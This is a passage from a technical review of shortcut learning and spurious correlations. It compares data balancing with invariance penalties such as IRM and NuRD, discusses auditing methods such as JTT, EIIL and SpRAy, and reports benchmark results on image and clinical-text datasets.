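| Label causes input | Unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Label causes input | Jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Input causes label | Labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Input causes label | Jointly balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Label causes input, with a hidden second cue | Jointly balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Label causes input, with entangled features | Jointly balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |

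Balancing provably leads to the best stable predictor if the original data meet two conditions. First, core features must be independent of the cue among examples with the same label. Second, once the cue is known, the rest of the input must give no further information about the label or the core features. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The proof assumes unlimited data and that only the link between label and cue changes.

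**Label causes input.** The first digit experiment meets both conditions. Red noise appeared on 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones, and balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy. A simple classifier could recover the noise colour 99.6% of the time from the features of the network trained without balancing, but only at chance level from those of the network trained with it.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* that, in this structure, each cue value adds a constant to a well-calibrated model's log-odds for the label, so the cue's effect can be removed after training. They propose using a second model to rewrite the input with each value of the cue, then averaging the original model's predictions. In the hospital example, a positive lung finding gives a 92% probability of illness with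 A's marker and 43% with B's. Since 65% of patients with a positive finding are at A, weighting the predictions by hospital share gives exactly 75%, the probability based on the finding alone. A simple average gives 68%, which is miscalibrated but still ranks patients correctly. In tests on six large language models, the method often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data. The method requires a known cue that the second model can edit without changing anything else.

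**Input causes label.** The review experiment violates the first condition because votes are a common effect of the text and the confounder. Balancing made the model more stable. Its accuracy was 57.4% on data like its training data and 58.3% without the link, while the accuracy of the model trained with balanced labels fell from 65.8% to 55.8%.

Schrouff and colleagues present the difference between 65.8% and 57.4% as a serious drawback of balancing. But much of it may reflect the loss of the shortcut, since the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate once the link was absent. Their comparison with penalized models is better evidence of a real loss, because at similar penalty strengths, models trained on the original reviews were more accurate across the test sets than models trained on balanced ones.

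In the third experiment, described earlier, balancing the noise colour left a second cue, the position of a green cross, in place. Adding a penalty on the noise colour reduced worst-group accuracy to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model rely on the cross alone.

In the last experiment, the colour of the noise entangled the label with the cue. The noise was one colour if either equalled 1 and another if both equalled 0. Balancing made the four combinations of label and cue equally common, but the colour still predicted the label. Two thirds of the images with the first colour had label 1, and none with the second did. The worst group was probably high digits (label 1) with the second colour, a combination that never occurred in training.

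This test was stricter than a correlation shift because it also changed how the colour depended on label and cue. Balancing still failed to remove the colour's influence, since the cue affected predictions even within the balanced data. A model that saw only the colour would, on average, give label 1 a probability of two thirds when the cue was 1 and one third when it was 0. At moderate strengths, a penalty that compared images with the same label markedly improved worst-group accuracy and brought test accuracy close to training accuracy.

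### Balancing first, then adding a penalty

The entangled case suggests using both remedies together, which two groups had already proposed for data where the label causes the input. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) reweight the examples by the joint balancing formula and add an MMD penalty, computed with the same weights, that grows when the features differ between cue values. They assume that the core features can be recovered exactly from the input, that the label influences the input only through them, and that every combination of label and cue occurs.

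After the weights balance the data, half the patients at each hospital are ill and the lung rule flags 50% at both, so the rule incurs no penalty even if all patients are compared. Makar and colleagues proved for linear models that, without the weights, requiring the features to match completely across cue values would exclude the best stable predictor, a problem the weights remove.

Under Makar and colleagues' assumptions, balancing alone would be enough with unlimited data. The penalty is useful because samples are finite and weighted estimates are noisy. In a linear model, it limits the weight on the direction that separates the average inputs for the two cue values, which leaves fewer ways to fit chance patterns. The benefit should be largest when the cue changes the input a lot, as when the background fills most of a photograph. A penalty that compares examples with the same label would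 also be valid and needs no balancing, but Makar and colleagues suspect that it is harder to estimate, because each small training batch has to be divided by label as well as cue.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines the remedies for a different reason. Its method, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), is designed for inputs that mix label and cue. Suppose one measurement equals the label minus the cue and another equals the label plus the cue, each with some noise. In balanced data the cue is unrelated to the label, but both measurements still help predict the label, so a model will use both. If the cue later tends to be twice the label, the first measurement falls as the label rises, and using it makes the model's predictions worse. The sum of the two measurements is safe because the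 cue cancels.

NuRD looks for such safe combinations by requiring that, in the balanced data, the cue adds no information about the label once the model's features are known. Puli and colleagues proved that a predictor based on features with this property never does worse, on average, than one that ignores the input, however the link between label and cue changes across domains. Among these features, those most informative about the label in the balanced data perform best in every such domain. The theorem assumes that label frequencies stay fixed and that inputs with the same label and cue have the same distribution in all domains.

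In a simulation with mixed measurements, NuRD with reweighting reached 58% accuracy after the link reversed, compared with 39% for ordinary training and 62% for the best safe linear combination. The comparison didn't include balancing alone, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

This requirement is also less strict than counterfactual invariance. For example, if one hospital's scans are blurrier, a faint shadow is weaker evidence there. A model could use the hospital's marker to judge the shadow's reliability without using it to guess the diagnosis. Counterfactual invariance would forbid this, so Puli and colleagues argue that it can be suboptimal. In practice, however, they use a stricter penalty than their theory requires. It makes the features themselves independent of the cue, which rules out keeping the marker as a feature. They chose it because training with the weaker requirement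 can get stuck on features that reflect only the cue.

### Where combining them fails

Makar and colleagues write that their results extend to other causal structures if the link between label and cue is purely spurious. This would require balancing to produce the data that would have arisen if the link had never existed. Schrouff and colleagues proved that balancing does not always do this, even though it makes label and cue independent. It can also create new correlations.

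In the invented reviews, for example, the link between tone and helpfulness is purely spurious. Balancing gives more weight to unhelpful upbeat reviews, of which 125 out of 150 are brief, and to helpful critical reviews, of which 125 out of 150 are detailed. Half the reviews of each tone were detailed before balancing, but afterwards the share is 40% for upbeat reviews and 60% for critical ones. A penalty that requires predictions to be independent of tone would not have discouraged the model from using detail in the original data, but it does in the balanced data. NuRD's requirement also fails in the balanced data because tone still adds information about helpfulness once detail is known. Among detailed reviews, 79% of upbeat ones are helpful, compared with 70% of critical ones.

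Schrouff and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulation. After balancing, they detected no link between the label and the cue (p = 0.34) but a clear new one between the core feature and the cue (p < 0.0001). In the Amazon experiment, the penalty made accuracy nearly constant across test sets when they trained on the original reviews. When they trained on balanced reviews, moderate penalties made accuracy less stable.

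The disagreement largely disappears once the source of the link is taken into account. If the input causes the label but the link comes only from selection, core features are independent of the cue among examples with the same label. They therefore meet the first condition for balancing, and the extension by Makar and colleagues holds. It fails when the link comes from confounding. For purely spurious links with no hidden second cue, the results fit together as follows:

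| Structure | Core features and cue in the original data | After balancing | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Independent given the label | Independent, with or without the label | Balancing, a penalty given the label, or balancing followed by either penalty |
| Input causes label, selection only | Independent given the label | Independent, with or without the label | The same |
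| Input causes label, confounding only | Independent over all examples | Correlated | A penalty over all examples, without balancing |

### IRM depends on the structure in another way

IRM needs to know each example's domain instead of its cue value, and it requires features to predict the label in the same way across domains. When the label causes the input, the probability of the label given a feature depends on how common the label is, so even the lung finding in the hospital example violates this condition. IRM therefore needs stable label frequencies across domains in this structure.

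Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, 2026) tested IRM on three text datasets with balanced labels. In two of them the text causes the label, and in the third the label causes the text. They created a spurious link between a cue and the label in each dataset in three ways, by letting the label generate the cue, by confounding and by selection. When the link reversed in the test data, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate.

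These results show that IRM can work for either causal direction, but the conditions were favourable. The strength of the link differed between the two training domains by design, and a complete reversal in testing gives the greatest advantage to a model that ignores the cue. The researchers also trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so it is unclear how IRM would behave when the whole network is trained.

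### When the diagram is uncertain

A developer may know the direction of causation but not whether there are hidden cues or entangled features. Schrouff and colleagues suggest using the remedies to diagnose these problems, and tried this on predicting blond hair in CelebA, with perceived gender as the cue. They assumed that the label causes the image. On a balanced test set, balancing the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and starting from a pretrained network raised it to 72.6%. Since a gap remained, poor features were probably not the only problem.

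The researchers then trained on the original data with a penalty that compared images with the same label. Entangled features should have made this penalty helpful, as in the digit experiment, but worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. They took this as a sign of another hidden cue. The diagnosis is tentative because the results varied widely between training runs and the balanced data showed no major correlation between blond hair and any other recorded attribute.

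## Auditing training data and models for spurious cues

Joint balancing requires the cue's value for each training example, and an invariance penalty requires domains across which the cue's correlation with the label varies. Many datasets record neither. Researchers look for the missing information in the data, in the mistakes of an initial model, or in explanations of that model's predictions.

### Tests on the data

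The simplest audit is to tabulate the label against each recorded property of the input or its source. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the counts for 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to tell primordial follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger.

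| | Primordial | Growing |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 776 | 117 |
| Large | 155 | 459 |

A rule that uses only size is right for 1,235 images, or 82%, while always predicting "primordial" is right for 62%. Such a table takes almost no effort to make, but it covers only properties that someone has recorded, and it can't show whether a link is spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates links that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water, from links that the sampling created, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. Comparing the dataset with independently collected data may expose the signature, but water will probably predict the label in the new data too.

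When nobody has recorded the cue, the auditor can look for it by hiding what the task should depend on and training a classifier on the rest of the input. In the two-hospital example, a classifier that saw only the corner with the marker would score 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. In MultiNLI, the auditor could hide the first sentence of each pair, since the second alone shouldn't reveal whether the two contradict each other. It often does, because the way the data were collected left many negation words in the contradictions (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021, *Just Train Twice*). A high score shows that the visible part predicts the label, but not that a model trained on the whole input would rely on it. A low score doesn't rule out spurious cues either, because some, such as the number of words that two sentences share, appear only when both parts are visible.

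Another test is to train a classifier to predict an example's source instead of its label. Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced this test as "Name That Dataset" in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. A simple classifier identified which of 12 image collections a picture came from at well above the chance rate of one in twelve. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three much larger and more varied collections, using a million training images from each. Their network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance, and a tiny network with 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%. As a control, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection. Networks trained on these could only memorize the training images, which suggests that the test doesn't find differences where there are none.

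The score doesn't show what the differences are. Liu and He argued that their network had learned something about image content, partly because its features also helped to recognize objects. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) traces much of the score to image size instead. The collections differ in original resolution, and resizing an image to a standard format leaves faint traces. Given 1,000 artificial textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in the DataComp collection, trained networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Networks given only the resizing traces, isolated by subtracting a resized copy from each original, identified the source 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% for networks trained on the images themselves.

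Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by content without using the source labels, and the three groups matched the three sources for only 47% of images. This figure may understate the differences in content, because clustering finds only the largest divisions. A simple classifier trained on the same features identified the source correctly 67% of the time, though it may have used some remaining traces of resizing.

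In a search for shortcuts, whether the source predicts the label matters more than whether a network recognizes the source from content or from resizing, since either can serve as a cue. In the two-hospital example, a network could still identify the hospital behind every scan after joint balancing, but knowing the hospital would no longer help it predict illness. Testing whether a network can guess the source is therefore useful only alongside a table of labels by source.

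### A first model's errors as a stand-in for rare groups

A model that relies on a cue makes most of its mistakes where the cue is misleading, so its errors can serve as a proxy for the rare groups. Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, trains an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and lists the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on all the data, with each listed example repeated several times.

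In the two-hospital example, a first model that follows the marker misclassifies 200 patients: the 100 healthy ones at A and the 100 ill ones at B. Including each of them four times in the training data gives every group 400 examples, which achieves joint balancing without using hospital labels.

The same procedure can do harm if the first model doesn't rely on the cue. Suppose the lung finding is right for 85% of patients, so that the first model follows it whenever it disagrees with the marker. The model's errors are the 150 patients with a misleading finding, spread over the four groups in proportion to their size. Repeating these patients four times leaves the marker right for 80% of the new training data but lowers the finding's accuracy to 59%. The second model would therefore rely on the marker. Mislabelled examples cause a similar problem, because a good model's correct predictions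 for them are counted as errors.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how strongly errors concentrate the rare groups. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and ε the share in which the first model's prediction departs from the cue. If departures are equally likely in all groups, then

share of rare-group examples among the errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

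With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, the share is 72%, compared with 5% in the whole dataset. If ε rises to 0.2, the share falls to 17%. The first model therefore has to make errors by relying heavily on the spurious cue, which is why JTT stops its training early. A network trained for long enough would fit every example and leave no errors to list.

Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and GroupDRO, which uses the group label of every training example. But JTT still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set, and found these labels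 essential.

Learning from Failure, a method Nam and colleagues published in 2020, deliberately makes the first model more biased. It trains that model with the loss (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each example's effect on the weights by *p*^*q*. With *q* = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an example at *p* = 0.9 and 0.20 for one at *p* = 0.1, so training concentrates on the examples the model already fits well.

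A second model trains alongside the biased one and weights each example by the biased model's cross-entropy loss divided by the sum of the two models' losses. An example with a loss of 3 under the biased model and 1 under the second gets a weight of 0.75. Liu and colleagues found that JTT did better in their experiments, despite being simpler.

### Domains inferred from a biased model

A first model can also supply domains for an invariance penalty. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps an ordinary trained model fixed and searches for the division of the data that maximizes an invariance penalty on that model's predictions. A new model then trains on the resulting domains with either an invariance penalty or GroupDRO.

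If the first model follows the marker in the two-hospital example, the search should put the 800 patients for whom the marker is right into one domain and the other 200 into a second. The lung finding is right for 75% of patients in both domains, so IRM keeps it. Hospital A's marker always goes with illness in one domain and always with health in the other, so IRM rejects it. Inferred domains can therefore be more useful than recorded ones. With the hospitals as domains, IRM could not reject the markers, because each occurred in only one domain.

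Garg and colleagues collected worst-group accuracies for several methods from earlier papers:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| JTT | Validation only | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | Validation only | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation only | 92.1% | 86.9% |

Small differences between these figures mean little, because the papers used different procedures. Still, deep feature reweighting did better than the two inference methods, JTT and EIIL, when all three had labels for the same part of the data. It trains its last layer on the validation examples, while JTT and EIIL use them only to choose settings.

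Some later methods find the domains differently. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses each one's confident mistakes on the other half. Because neither network trains on the half where its mistakes are counted, memorization doesn't mask them. The method also needs no group labels for validation.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not use a separate first model. During training, it measures how much closer each example's features are to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. It splits the data at the median of this margin, applies an invariance penalty to the two halves, and then refits the last layer on balanced validation data. Average worst-group accuracy across the benchmarks was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The scores for earlier methods again come from other papers.

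A median split is simple but coarse. If rare groups make up 5% of the data and all of them fall in the low-margin half, they are only 10% of that half. The cue then agrees with the label for 90% of examples in that half and 100% in the other, a much weaker contrast between domains than an ideal version of EIIL would produce.

### Why pooled data cannot identify the unstable cue

All these methods assume something about the first model or about which features networks learn first. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. Their example has two binary features, which can be the shape and colour of a digit. In a pooled dataset of 10,000 images, the counts are as follows:

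| Features that match the label | Images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6,375 |
| Shape only | 1,125 |
| Colour only | 2,125 |
| Neither | 375 |

Shape predicts the label correctly for 75% of the pooled images and colour for 85%. These figures could come from Colored MNIST, where shape was right 75% of the time in both training domains, and colour was right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Shape is then the core feature. But the figures could also come from two domains where colour was right 85% of the time in both, and shape was right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both cases produce the same distribution of pooled images and labels, so an algorithm that sees only these cannot tell the two cases apart, even with unlimited data.

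Lin and colleagues built both versions from handwritten digits. In each test set, the spurious feature was right only 10% of the time.

| Method | True domains given | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the core feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

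EIIL matched IRM on the first version of the dataset and failed on the second. Colour is the better predictor in both pooled datasets, so EIIL's initial model relies on it, and the domains EIIL infers from that model make colour look unstable. This is correct for the first version, but in the second, colour is the core feature. IRM found the core feature in both versions when given the true domains.

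The general theorem defines core features as the direct causes of the label. It shows that whenever pooled data contain a spurious feature, another process could have generated the same data with different core features, including some that were spurious in the original process. This doesn't imply that JTT or EIIL will usually fail, because they assume that networks learn the spurious cue first, which is often true of the standard datasets. A validation set labelled for the spurious cue also adds information that the pooled data lack, but whoever labels it must already have decided what the cue is.

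Lin and colleagues suggest using an extra variable instead, such as when or where each example was recorded. Their method, ZIN, learns to assign examples to domains from this variable alone. For each domain, it compares the loss of a shared classifier with that of a classifier refitted to the domain, then sums the differences to get a penalty. ZIN trains the assignment to maximize this penalty and the model's features to minimize it together with the ordinary loss.

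This works only if the cue's relationship with the label changes with the extra variable while the core feature's relationship with the label stays the same. For example, if doctors at a hospital changed their definition of pneumonia in 2020, splitting the data into domains by year would make the lung finding look unstable too. Lin and colleagues derived conditions under which their method identifies the core features, and proved them necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting.

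### Clustering explanation heatmaps

Errors show where a model fails, but not which parts of the input it used. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups training examples by explanations of the model's predictions.

The method first computes a heatmap for each image. A common technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the network's output backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the output.

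SpRAy then links each heatmap to its most similar neighbours, reduces the resulting network to a few coordinates, and looks for clusters. A person inspects the clusters and decides which reflect a shortcut. In one demonstration, half the images of the digit zero were red and all other images were white. The zeros formed two clusters, one in which the model used the colour and one in which it used the shape.

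Delzer and Bender found SpRAy much harder to use when the cue was less obvious. In a set of 1,000 portraits, the task was to detect a smile and the cue was the opacity of a watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with an opaque watermark, but only six of them belonged there. In tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that partly covered a few of them, and missed the colour difference between hospitals. In a hair-colour dataset, the clusters often followed the background instead of the intended cue, gender. Some of these unexpected clusters may reflect real cues, since both the bar and the background seemed to correlate with the label in these small samples.

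Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew most of them by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. The best network layer for computing the heatmaps also varied between datasets. The researchers knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have obtained the same groups.

### Weak slices and their descriptions

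A *weak slice* is a subset of the data on which a model does badly, whether or not anyone knows what its members have in common. Garg and colleagues find such slices by building a tree. A network first predicts the class, and the method sends correctly classified training examples to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" one. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the process can repeat. The tree remains part of the final model, so the model also assigns each new example to a branch.

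The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water in Waterbirds and 73% of the blond men in CelebA. In a dataset of skin images, they received only 47% of the benign cases without a coloured patch. These figures measure recall, so a branch could capture most of a rare group and still consist mainly of other images. A hard branch can also contain blurred or mislabelled images, and the method doesn't identify what the images in a branch have in common.

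To balance the data, someone still has to name the cue that distinguishes the slice. They can compare examples from the easy and hard branches, or use a model that represents images and text in a shared space. With such a model, they subtract the class's average representation from the slice's and look for the phrases closest to the difference. For misclassified waterbirds, a phrase such as "in a forest" would suggest that the background is the cue.

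A description obtained in this way is only a hypothesis. It may fit the slice without identifying the cause of the errors, and a cue with no common name, such as a trace of resizing, may not produce a useful description. To test it, the auditor can label the suspected property on a sample, tabulate it against the class, and check whether editing only that property changes the predictions.

### From detection to correction

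Delzer and Bender tested the whole process from finding groups to correcting a model, under deliberately difficult conditions. They used five image datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a face is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Whether hair is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains cancer | Colour cast of two hospitals |
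| Follicles | Stage of a follicle | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four, they made two training sets of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the four groups made up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the images. In the asymmetric version, the cue was evenly distributed in one class and almost constant in the other, which gave shares of 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%. Each rare group had ten images, eight for training and two for validation. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

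The researchers trained one small network from random initial weights on each training set. Validation accuracy was often high because the validation data had the same imbalance as the training data. For symmetric Camelyon17, it was 99.0%, compared with 55.3% on a balanced test set.

They then tried to correct each network with five methods. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) and GroupDRO work as described earlier, except that GroupDRO started from the biased network. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue by comparing images of the same class with and without it. P-ClArC removes this direction from the features, while RR-ClArC adds a penalty that grows with the output's sensitivity to it.

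Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to edit each picture until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edit probably altered a spurious cue, and CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label. This adds examples to the rare groups without requiring group labels.

Each cell below gives the average accuracy over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy, both in percent. All methods except CFKD received the true groups. The last row gives the mean of the nine results above it.

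| Training set | Uncorrected | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
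| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
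| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine training sets, but the comparison favours it. Its teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data unavailable to the other methods. DFR had to reuse training images. Its balanced set usually contained only 32 pictures, and the network already classified most or all of them correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 pictures and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. Its low scores are therefore evidence about very small rare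 groups rather than balancing in general. The study also didn't test penalties that compare domains, such as IRM.

SpRAy produced usable groups for only five of the nine training sets. The second column below shows how many of the images it assigned to each rare group had the correct cue label. For Follicles, the rare groups are the two smaller ones. The other columns have the same format as before.

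| Training set | Correct cue labels in rare groups | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% and 82% | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20% and 58% | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 82% | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
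| Follicles | 76% and 63% | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

Most scores fell, but some rose. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored seven points higher with SpRAy's groups than with the true ones. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so the difference is probably due to chance in how the researchers selected the final models.

They selected models by average group accuracy on the validation set, where each rare group usually had two images. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A model that generally classifies half of a rare group's images correctly has a one-in-four chance of getting both validation images right. A search over many settings is therefore likely to find some model that does well by luck. This mattered most for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings.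 GroupDRO and DFR have few, which probably made their results more consistent.

On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC worked best on test data when it removed the cue's direction at the sixth layer, but its validation score was highest at the first layer. On Smiling with SpRAy's groups, the RR-ClArC model that ranked twelfth in validation would have done about as well in testing as the best model with true groups, while the top-ranked model reached only 57.0%. In that case, useful corrections existed despite the noisy training labels, but the validation data did not identify them.

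A better selection rule can't fully compensate for having only two validation images from a group. If a model is right half the time on that group, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 35 points with two images and five points with 100. If the group makes up 1% of the data, finding 100 validation examples takes about 10,000 randomly chosen images, or a targeted search by someone who already knows the cue.

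## Experiments with known groups

When researchers record the spurious cue for every example, they can compare balancing with invariance penalties without errors from having to identify the cue first. In these experiments, balancing has mostly done better than the common penalties, though in one study a penalty that used the same group labels as balancing did slightly better.

### A reversed link between source and label

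Tan and colleagues published the most direct comparison in May 2026 with their DeconDTN-Toolkit. The toolkit combines texts from two sources, creates a link between source and label in the training data, and reverses it in the test data. The main experiments used three datasets:

- SHAC contains clinical notes from two institutions. The task is to detect mentions of drug abuse.
- MIMIC-Location contains notes from the first 48 hours of hospital stays. The task is to predict death in hospital, and the two "sources" are emergency admissions and other admissions.
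- HateSpeech combines posts from a white supremacist forum with synthetic texts. The task is to detect hate speech.

The toolkit measures the link with log α, the log ratio introduced earlier between the two sources' shares of positive texts, here in base 10. In training, log α is −0.6, so 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other are positive, as in the two-hospital example. In the main test, log α is 0.6, which swaps these shares. Each source and each label always makes up half the data, so only the link changes. MIMIC-Location is also similar in size to the example, with roughly 1,000 training notes and about 100 in each rare group.

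For each method, the researchers trained BERT with 16 random combinations of settings and kept the combination with the best validation score. They then repeated the training with five random seeds. The table shows accuracy after the reversal. The last column gives the mean for three more datasets, in which the cue was a patient's sex, a text's genre or whether a comment mentioned Black people.

| Method | SHAC | MIMIC-Location | HateSpeech | Mean | Mean, other cues |
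|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Reweighting ("upsampling") | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Subsampling ("downsampling") | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| CORAL | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| MMD | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| DANN | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| CDANN (DANN with the label as an extra input) | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

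Tan and colleagues call this score worst-group accuracy, but their groups seem to be the two sources rather than the four combinations of label and source. Changing the mix of the four combinations would not change a model's accuracy within any of them, but this score changed almost linearly with log α as the researchers varied log α from −1 to 1 (R² between 0.86 and 0.97). The score is therefore best read as accuracy at the worse source.

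Balancing had the highest mean in both sets of datasets, but its advantage varied. On SHAC, all the methods in the table were within four percentage points of each other, and CDANN did as well as balancing. On MIMIC-Location, balancing gained ten points but still reached only 47% at the worse source, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Standard deviations between seeds ranged from one to six points on the first three datasets, so the small differences among the penalties mean little.

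The second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how well a model ranks positive texts above negative ones, with 1 as a perfect score. When the researchers ranked texts from both sources together, the mean for the first three datasets was 0.69 with ordinary training, 0.75 with reweighting and 0.76 with subsampling. When they ranked each source separately and averaged the results, the scores were 0.74, 0.76 and 0.73, in the same order. This suggests that balancing mainly removed an offset between the sources and did little to help the model distinguish positive from negative texts within a source.

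### Why the penalties did so little

IRM can do little in this design because the source is both the cue and the domain, and the label shares at the two sources mirror each other. As in the two-hospital example, a classifier can use the source without incurring any IRM penalty. GroupDRO had the same difficulty and averaged 0.57, the same as ordinary training. However, it weighted the two sources here instead of the four combinations of label and source, so this result is little evidence of how GroupDRO performs in its usual form.

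CORAL, MMD and DANN compare all texts from the two sources, although according to the causal analysis by Tan and colleagues, they should compare only texts with the same label. CDANN comes closest to doing this, and its results ranged from joint best on SHAC to six points below ordinary training on HateSpeech.

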